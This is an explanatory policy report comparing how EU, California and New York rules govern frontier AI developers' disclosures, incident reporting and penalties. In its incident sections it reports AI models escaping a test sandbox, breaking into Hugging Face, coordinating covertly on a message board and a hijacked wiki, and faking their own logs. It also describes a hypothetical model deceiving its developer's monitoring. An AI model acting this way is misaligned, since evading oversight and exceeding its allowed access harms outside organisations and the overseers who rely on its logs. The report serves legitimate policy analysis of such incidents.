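This resembles a licence in that a company may not operate without it, but the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a company that files properly and pays. None of the listed items concerns what a model can do, though the office may ask for more, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is under 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

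The most useful result may be the list of filers, which the office must publish. Outsiders can often only estimate how much compute was used to train a model, but a company that files acknowledges that it is a large frontier developer. Journalists and researchers can then look for its framework and transparency reports, and ask why a competitor with a similar model isn't on the list.

The public might not see the ownership details, because the act does not specify whether the list should include anything besides the developers' names. It prohibits the office from publishing the contacts. The act exempts incident reports from the freedom of information law but does not exempt the statements, so someone could request them, subject to that law's ordinary exceptions.

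The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the act among large developers in "pro rata shares", a phrase the act leaves undefined. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the cost. These payments give the office a source of money for technical staff, which the chairs of the EU code thought the AI Office badly needed.

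### Models in New York and the exemptions

The act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Wherever its developer is based, a chatbot that anyone in the country can use is deployed partly in New York. To stay outside the act, a company would have to develop the model and serve all its customers outside the state.

The act's geographic limit matters most before a model is released. Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model on computers in Texas and lets only its Californian staff use it. New York's act would not apply to that model, so the company would not have to file summaries about it in New York, even if it was already filing them in California. If employees in a New York office began using the model, it would arguably be operating partly in the state, and the company would then have to file summaries there too.

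Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The largest universities have well over $500 million in annual revenue, so without this exemption, one that trained a frontier model could face the full set of duties. A university that sold access to its model would have trouble justifying that as academic research. The June bill's exemption covered accredited universities anywhere, not only in New York.

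The act separately exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state, and an associated institute, and does not limit their exemption to academic research. These exemptions probably have little effect for now, because few academic bodies could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

### The power to require more

Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office.

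The "may consider" sentence makes more sense as permission to adopt such requirements, read together with the general rulemaking power before it. A company could argue that the words do not give officials power to impose anything, but that reading would leave the sentence almost pointless, since officials need no statute to consider an idea.

The third example, sending the office a copy of the framework, would add little unless the copy was unredacted, because companies already have to post their frameworks online. A rule requiring unredacted copies would restore much of the access that the June bill gave the Attorney General and bring New York closer to the EU, where the AI Office receives full frameworks.

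The office could probably also require the disclosures about evaluators' access and independence that California's legislators removed from SB 53. California would generally need new legislation to add such duties.

The power concerns information, so it would be a weak basis for a rule that capped acceptable risk or required approval before release. It probably could not support an audit duty either, because hiring an auditor goes beyond reporting what the company already knows. In September 2026 Hochul raised the possibility of looking into an AI "kill switch", as Spangler reported. Under section 1429 the office could plausibly ask whether a company can shut down its models, but a new statute would be a safer basis for requiring companies to build that ability.

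### Registration and rules by December 2026

The new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. His background suits the office's task of checking filings, but the office will need other skills to judge whether a developer tested a model well.

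DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). News coverage up to early December mentioned no proposed rule under section 1429. Unless the office acts quickly, companies will begin complying without official guidance on how much detail a framework needs. The office's first annual report, due in January 2028, must include any changes the office recommends to the act.

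The federal government may also try to stop the law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers inconsistent with federal policy. When Hochul announced Gilman's appointment, the White House responded that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. That objection is weaker for the disclosure duties, because New York's closely follow those in SB 53, but registration and any rules under section 1429 would add requirements that SB 53 doesn't have.

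On the day the portal opened, Hochul also announced a New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Its tasks include examining whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (CBS News, 2026). *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) described the centre as a way to check companies' work "instead of taking their word". The RAISE Act gives the centre no right to test unreleased models or inspect a developer's records. The centre can examine systems available to the public, but it would need a developer's cooperation or further legal powers to repeat the tests behind a transparency report.

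## Who is covered and what is due when: the three texts applied to the same developers

A company that releases one model in the EU, California and New York may have to produce a long report in one place and nothing in the others. Three hypothetical developers, each releasing a general-purpose model in all three places, illustrate how this happens.

- A trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has $2 billion in annual revenue and has signed the EU code.
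- B used the same amount of compute but has only $100 million in revenue. It has not signed the code.
- C has $2 billion in revenue but used 3 × 10^25 operations. It has not signed either.

### Which duties reach each company

Developer A has every duty under all three regimes. Its model's training compute is far above the EU's threshold and twice the states' threshold, and its revenue is four times the threshold for a "large" frontier developer.

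B is a frontier developer in both states but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to provide a framework, a summary of risk assessments, internal-use summaries or, in New York, a disclosure statement.

In the EU, B's low revenue does not exempt it. If B signed the code of practice and qualified as a small or mid-sized company, it could shorten its Model Reports to fit its capacity, make a single board member responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations. Its deadlines would stay the same.

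At the $2 chip-hour price used earlier to illustrate New York's old cost test, B's training run would cost about $286 million, nearly three times its revenue, so B would probably be a startup that depends on investors' money. If B's revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028. Neither state law provides a grace period, so B would need its framework ready that day.

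C has no duties under either state law, not even the basic report. Only the EU rules cover C, which has a better chance than A or B of persuading the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. The state laws could come to apply to C without a new model, because both count later training by the same developer towards a model's total. More than 7 × 10^25 further operations would take that total past 10^26 and make C a large frontier developer.

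Like Meta, B and C do not have to produce the code's documents or meet its dates, but they must still notify the Commission of their models. If they signed the code, they would follow the same EU calendar as A.

### How many developers each regime reaches

New York's public list of filers should provide an official count of large developers in 2027. The figures available now are projections from spring 2025, and they are mostly for models rather than developers.

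*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 operations. It projected about 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 for the later date. It counted each large training run once, however many fine-tuned versions followed.

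*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) started from 24 known models above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. Its forecasting model gave 23 for that date, with median growth factors of 1.96 for 2025 and 1.71 for 2026, which implies about 77 models by the end of 2026 (23 × 1.96 × 1.71). The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25, 81 of them also above 10^26. About half the models over the EU threshold would then be in C's position, too small for the state laws.

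Estimating the number of developers from the number of models requires an assumption about how many models each company trains. If the average is between three and six, 30 models would mean 5 to 10 developers above the state threshold, and 77 models would mean 13 to 26 above the EU threshold. Using Epoch's lowest and highest estimates would widen the state range to between 2 and 27. Most companies above 10^26 operations are probably large, since few others can pay for such a training run. There may therefore be only a handful of companies like B.

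SB 53 therefore covers an estimated 5 to 10 large frontier developers, and the RAISE Act covers nearly all of them too. In the EU, the estimate is 10 to 25 companies. This is lower than the raw calculation because some developers do not sell there and others may win exemptions. The code's chairs had assumed 5 to 15, which now looks realistic only if the Commission exempts many models like C's.

These estimates also depend on outsiders' guesses about compute. Epoch AI looked for large models from lesser-known laboratories by searching public leaderboards for scores at least as high as the lowest score among the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. That method becomes less reliable as training improves, because a newer model can reach the same scores with fewer operations.

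### A's calendar before release

Suppose A plans to release its first covered model on Monday 1 March 2027. It starts training on 1 September 2026, already knowing how large the run will be, and finishes 120 days later, on 30 December.

California's duties begin first, at the start of training, so A would need a published framework on 1 September, six months before release. A could argue for a later date, because AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted law, requires the framework to apply to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At a steady pace, A's run would pass that point around 31 October. The earlier date is safer, since the legislature defined developers by the start of training.

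In the EU, A must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting the model to cross the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 September. The code then requires A to confirm its framework, meaning to give it final internal approval, within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release. Those deadlines fall on 13 October 2026 and 15 February 2027, so A must confirm the framework by the earlier date. The AI Office must receive it within five business days of confirmation, by 20 October.

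The February date would be decisive only if A notified the Commission on or after 18 January. A company might notify then if a late round of extra training unexpectedly took a smaller model over 10^25 FLOP, but a training run of A's size would pass that threshold in its first week.

New York's act applies from 1 January 2027. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), would let A file its disclosure statement as late as the day of release if A did all its work outside the state. Filing by 1 January is the cautious choice, because EconoTimes reports that date as the registration deadline. A's New York framework is due on the same timetable, and one document can serve both California and New York if it is detailed enough for New York.

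External evaluation also takes time. The code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, which would fill 1 to 26 February. If A first had to find evaluators through a public call open for another 20 business days, the call would have to run from 4 to 29 January. A company that began looking in February would struggle to finish by 1 March or to show that it had searched early.

### Release day and the months after it

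On 1 March, developer A must give the EU AI Office its Model Report and publish its transparency report for California and New York. A single system card can satisfy both states because the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) sets the same deadline as California's law.

If A sends an interim report and the AI Office accepts that A is acting in good faith, A has until 22 March to submit the full Model Report. Neither state offers an equivalent extension, so A's summary of its test results could be online three weeks before the AI Office receives the results themselves.

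None of the three regimes imposes a waiting period between disclosure and release. A could publish its report, file with the AI Office and open the model to customers at the same time. The EU comes closest, with a two-week gap between confirming the framework and releasing the model, but that gap runs from A's own internal approval. It also has little effect on A's next model, because the framework will already exist.

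The later dates depend partly on when each clock starts:

- 1 April 2027: the first internal-use summary in California, if A's staff began using the model on 1 January and A counts three months from then. The law fixes no starting date. New York's summary is due at the same time if the model was developed or used there.
- 1 September 2027: the six-monthly update of the Model Report, unless an exception applies. If A filed the full report on 22 March, it might argue for 22 September. California's yearly review of the framework also falls on 1 September, counted from first publication.
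- 1 March 2028: the EU's yearly assessment of the framework, counted from the model's release.

Revising a framework brings further deadlines. If A used one framework for all three regimes and materially revised it on Tuesday 1 June 2027, it would have to get the new version to the AI Office by 8 June. The public in California and New York might not see it until 1 July.

If A released a substantially modified model on 15 June, it would need a new transparency report that day. In the EU, if A confirmed its updated Model Report on 14 June, the AI Office's copy would be due by 21 June, five business days later. The extension of 15 business days also applies to updates and could move the full filing to 12 July, nearly four weeks after release.

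### Six months of internal use

Now suppose A gives the finished model only to its own staff on 1 March, and they use it to write software and run experiments. A then releases the model to customers on 1 September 2027.

The California office would be the first to receive any information about the model's use. If the count starts on 1 March, A's summaries would be due on 1 June and 1 September, provided A had assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use. A could instead tell the office that it would file once a year. If that schedule counted as reasonable, the first summary might arrive in March 2028, six months after the model's public release.

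New York would receive summaries on the same two dates if staff there used the model. If A instead kept the model out of the state until September, New York would receive no summaries before release.

The AI Office would have A's framework from October 2026 and would know from the notification that a large model was coming. It could ask A to document its decision that the risks of using the model were acceptable, because the code covers internal use as well as release. But the Model Report, which includes the test results and samples, would not be due until 1 September, or 22 September with the extension.

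A might try to delay even the notification by arguing that its internal use kept the model outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the Commission agreed, the framework might not be due until 18 August 2027, and the AI Office's copy might not be due until 25 August. The argument would be weak if A already used the model to write its commercial software, and weaker still if A had planned the release from the start.

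The public would learn the least. It could read A's framework, which describes in general terms how A manages internal use, and might find A on New York's list of filers, but none of the required public documents would have to mention the model before 1 September. Under both statutes, summaries of internal-use assessments go to a state office in confidence, although Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes them as part of the public transparency report. A might have to summarise some of the same assessments in its transparency report if it had made them under its framework, but only once it released the model.

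If B did the same thing with an equally capable model, neither California nor New York would receive a summary. Unless a critical safety incident occurred, B could use the model internally for years without telling either state anything about it.

### The documents side by side

The table gives the general rule for each document and shows which of the three invented companies must produce it. "Release" means placing a model on the market under the EU code, or deploying it under the state laws.

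| Document | Recipient | Public or confidential | Deadline | Class of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a covered model | European Commission | The developer need not publish it | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer expects it to | Any developer of a model above 10^25 operations (A, B, C) |
| EU safety framework | AI Office | Confidential; public summary only if necessary | Confirmed within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; filed within five business days | Signatories with a covered model (A) |
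| Model Report | AI Office | Confidential; public summary only if necessary | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Signatories with a covered model (A) |
| Six-monthly Model Report update | AI Office | Confidential; public summary only if necessary | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Signatories with a covered model (A) |
| Other evidence of compliance with the AI Act | AI Office | Confidential | No date in the code | Non-signatories with a covered model (B, C) |
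| State framework | Everyone | Public, with redactions | California: once the company is a large developer; New York: the same, from 1 January 2027; material changes within 30 days | Large frontier developers (A) |
| Transparency report: basic facts | Everyone | Public, with redactions | By release | All frontier developers (A, B) |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Everyone | Public, with redactions | By release | Large frontier developers (A) |
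| Internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's DIGIT | Confidential | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; New York must agree to it | Large frontier developers (A) |
| Disclosure statement | New York's DIGIT | Filed with the state, which publishes a list of filers | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in New York; renewed at least every two years | Large frontier developers (A) |

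## Incident reporting rules and their first test in summer 2026

Developers must also report certain events within days of learning about them, whether or not a release is near. California and New York call these events critical safety incidents, and the EU calls them serious incidents. The state laws mostly require reports only after injury or catastrophe, while the EU rules cover a much wider range of harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, but California officials said state law did not require a report.

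### The four critical safety incidents

Both states use the same four definitions. In the enacted text of SB 53, archived by AGORA, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
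- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Weight theft or loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to reach the scale given in the definition of that term. If a model carried out a cyberattack on its own that caused $300 million in damage but hurt no one, the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold.

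Deception is the only one of the four incident types that does not require harm, so only reports of it can alert officials before anyone is hurt. It also has the most conditions.

The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety framework. It also covers models that a company has never released, since the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. The other items on the form are the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state offices are only required to review developers' reports.

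### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which AI directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot contributed to one user's severe mental illness, its developer might have to report it in the EU. California and New York would require a report only if the case also involved loss of control and bodily injury.

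Commitment 9 of the EU code, on incident reporting, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission's text gives as examples cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, including theft by the model itself. A signatory might dispute this addition because the code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches as such. But the code sets a separate deadline for these breaches, which would have little purpose if a breach counted only when it also caused one of the Act's listed harms.

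The Commission has not resolved the question in its draft guidance on serious incidents. The law firm Freshfields pointed out that the draft covers only high-risk AI systems, which have their own reporting duty under Article 73 of the Act.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code sets fixed deadlines for signatories. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, only has to meet the general standard.

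The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. In the initial report, a signatory gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence that the model was involved. The signatory also describes its response and any action it recommends to officials.

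Later reports must also analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office should therefore learn why an incident happened, whereas a Californian report could be a single paragraph. To encourage candour, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

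### Deadlines for different kinds of harm

The table applies the rules to six events. New York's deadlines take effect in January 2027.

| Event | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No special deadline |
| Loss of control of a model causes a death | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
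| Loss of control of a model causes a serious injury | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| A model permanently disrupts critical infrastructure, with no injuries and under $1 billion in damage | No report | No report | 2 days |
| Someone steals model weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring outside a test and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | 15 days | 72 hours | No incident report |

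The EU deadlines apply to the initial report, and the code allows for exceptional circumstances. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York don't require follow-up reports.

The 24-hour rule gives officials limited early warning because it applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred. In those cases, it can warn officials only of further harm. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

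### What starts each clock

Suppose that on 1 June 2027 an AI agent escapes its operator's control, permanently disables part of a water plant and injures a worker. On 3 June the developer receives logs from the plant that point strongly to the developer's model. Its own investigation confirms the link on 10 June.

In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The logs would probably meet that standard, so the report would be due on 6 June. The developer could cite the word "or" in the New York State Senate's text and count from its own determination on 10 June, but then the reasonable-belief test would have no effect.

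California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define "discovering". A cautious company would count from 3 June and report by 18 June. Another might argue that it had discovered only a possible incident on 3 June, and report by 25 June.

Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, so it can't wait for a full investigation. The limit for critical infrastructure is two days, so the report would be due on 5 June.

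All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company with poor monitoring could report very late without missing one. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and business customers how to report incidents. The state laws leave the method of finding incidents to each large developer's framework.

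### Stolen weights and a deceptive model

If hackers copied a frontier model's weights from a signatory's servers, the company would have five days to tell the AI Office, even if the hackers had not yet used the model. The thieves could later remove its safeguards and use it for attacks, so a prompt report would give governments some time to prepare.

Neither California nor New York would normally require a company to report the theft of a model's weights, because the definition covers theft only if it results in death or injury. The state laws count intangible property, but stealing weights worth over $1 billion still wouldn't qualify as a catastrophic risk, which must involve the model itself doing something, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading control. If the thieves later used the model to injure someone, the theft would become reportable, but too late for officials to prepare.

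In California and New York, a developer may have to report that a model deceived it even if the deception caused no damage. Suppose a company's engineers use an unreleased model to write software, and the model falsifies records to hide that it has given itself access to restricted systems. The company would have to report this within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York if the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first. It might conclude that the model was hiding a harmless shortcut, and officials would need the company's logs to challenge that conclusion.

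The EU code would probably class this as a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories include data on near misses in their reports on related serious incidents, but do not have to report a near miss by itself. If the deception undermined the company's case that the model's risks were acceptable, the AI Office might still hear about it through an updated Model Report.

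### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent such attacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were searching for answers to the test, and they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

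OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) found an improvised message board and that 700 joined the attack.

The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, it informed Hugging Face and published its first statement, which called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

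In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after agents caused an outage in an internal system, but the leaders handling it did not realise the significance of the message board. If that breach of OpenAI's own systems was serious enough to count under the EU code, the five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

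This sequence exposes a gap in all three texts, which do not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when senior staff understand it, while a regulator could argue that one team's observations are enough. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published the findings of their outside investigation on 26 August, but Mission Local reported that they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew.

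### Why California said no report was due

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is easy to accept for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and no public estimate put the damage near $1 billion.

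Deception is harder to rule out. The law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

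Some of the known facts also fit the definition. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reported that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Some of the unauthorised communication began in May during training, before the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The definition covers internal models, so it could apply even though OpenAI never released the main model. That model would still have to exceed 10^26 operations. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but did not give a figure.

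OpenAI could argue that breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deception, and that a hacking test in a locked environment naturally invites attempts to escape. It could also argue that models trying to cheat on a test did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. This last argument would be awkward because OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities made loss-of-control incidents possible.

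The case for a report is therefore stronger than Snow's testimony suggests. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, a report would have been due on 4 August.

A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true but does not address the deception clause. The same question could arise in New York from January 2027, because the state's definition is identical. The company would have 72 hours to decide.

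### What OpenAI told the EU

As a signatory of the EU code, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cyberattack by its models. The initial report was due by 25 July, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the attack.

OpenAI disclosed its incident to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), which argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). If so, OpenAI met the deadline for making contact, but it is less certain that it filed a formal report with everything Commitment 9 requires.

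The Act may not have required a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which weakens this argument because OpenAI described only the other model as "pre-release".

The code also commits signatories to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its recitals include development before release in that lifecycle. A signatory that failed to report an incident involving an unreleased model would therefore seem to break the code. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, so if the Act did not apply to the model, the Commission might have no legal basis for punishing the signatory. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. An attack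 carried out entirely by an unreleased model would be an obvious example.

### Later incidents and the Commission's questions

Two more OpenAI cases showed that the European reporting threshold is uncertain. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Commission later said that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when it was filed.

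The wiki case caused no theft or measurable damage, so it is unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied. If a deadline did apply, the date of the report would matter. According to The Next Web, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the episode weeks before the company acknowledged it.

OpenAI did not formally report the other case, which the Commission called the "RubyGems" incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. The article added that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies. The Commission evidently distinguishes between being in contact with a company and receiving a report, so its statement that OpenAI had "informed" it about Hugging Face may not mean that OpenAI filed a formal report.

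By October the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to either case.

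### How OpenAI and Californian politicians responded

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and began requiring automated monitoring of more of its training and tests. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company asked the state to extend the law to serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

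Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident.

The text of SB 1047 supports him. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, such as a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. This would have applied even if nobody was hurt and the developer found no deception. People could still have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

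Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's incident thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could act without an incident report. He opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public.

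Bonta could investigate because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI acknowledged its part in it. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar incidents. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Reports filed under the state rules will not show this if the rules do not cover such incidents. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues concluded in November that California still needed to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

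### What the public will see

Individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws in both states. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

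If SB 53 covers only 5 to 10 large developers, even an anonymized description of an unusual incident could easily identify the company, especially if journalists had already covered it. Cal OES may therefore publish little more than totals. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing happened, that developers missed incidents or that they decided the definitions did not apply. The figures probably will not include the Hugging Face attack unless someone has reported it and Cal OES changes its view.

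New York's yearly reports begin on 1 January 2028. They must contain the same kind of anonymised information, along with anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office can therefore discuss near misses and incidents outside the four definitions, including those it learns about from the news.

Both states may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state rule, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The federal rule could qualify without requiring reports to the state. If most companies chose that option, the state offices might have little to summarise.

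The EU code does not provide for a comparable public report, and the AI Office must keep the filings confidential. The public learned that there was a wiki report and none for RubyGems because Commission spokespeople confirmed this to journalists. Neither Cal OES nor the Commission appears to have disclosed how many incident reports it had received by early December 2026.

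## Penalties, enforcement and alleged breaches in 2026

A large developer that breaks its disclosure duties can face a fine hundreds of times higher in the EU than in California or New York. But California has taken the strongest action so far by suing OpenAI in November 2026. The laws cited on the front of its complaint are older and more general than SB 53.

### Maximum penalties

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as enacted, a large frontier developer risks a civil penalty if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. New York penalizes the same violations, but its maximum penalty triples after the first violation. In both states, the amount depends on the violation's severity.

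| Regime | Breach | Maximum | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any of the four failures above | $1 million per violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| New York | Any of the four failures above | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| New York | No current disclosure statement, or uncorrected false information in one | $1,000 a day | The state's DIGIT office, after a hearing |
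| EU | Breach of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, or failure to cooperate with the Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, an EU fine of 3% would be €600 million ($690 million at $1.15 to the euro), or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum penalty for a single violation, about €870,000, would be about 23 minutes of revenue. To reach $690 million, California would have to prove 690 violations and win the maximum for each, and New York would have to do the same for 231.

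The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The EU could fine Developer B, the hypothetical startup with $100 million in revenue, up to €15 million, about 17% of its revenue. B's lighter duties in California and New York carry no penalty under either state act, because the acts' penalty sections cover only large frontier developers. California's Attorney General could perhaps treat a breach by B as an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

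Customers and competitors cannot sue for the penalties in California or New York. Under the New York State Senate's text, the act creates no private right of action, and a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. That argument could help a company whose customer had removed a model's safeguards, but it would not excuse a missing framework.

Neither state act defines what counts as a single violation. If a company went a year without publishing a framework, the Attorney General might count one violation, or one for each model released in that time. The total penalty could therefore depend more on how a court counts violations than on the maximum for each one.

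### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission's powers in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. They allow it to request information, then test models, and then issue orders and impose fines.

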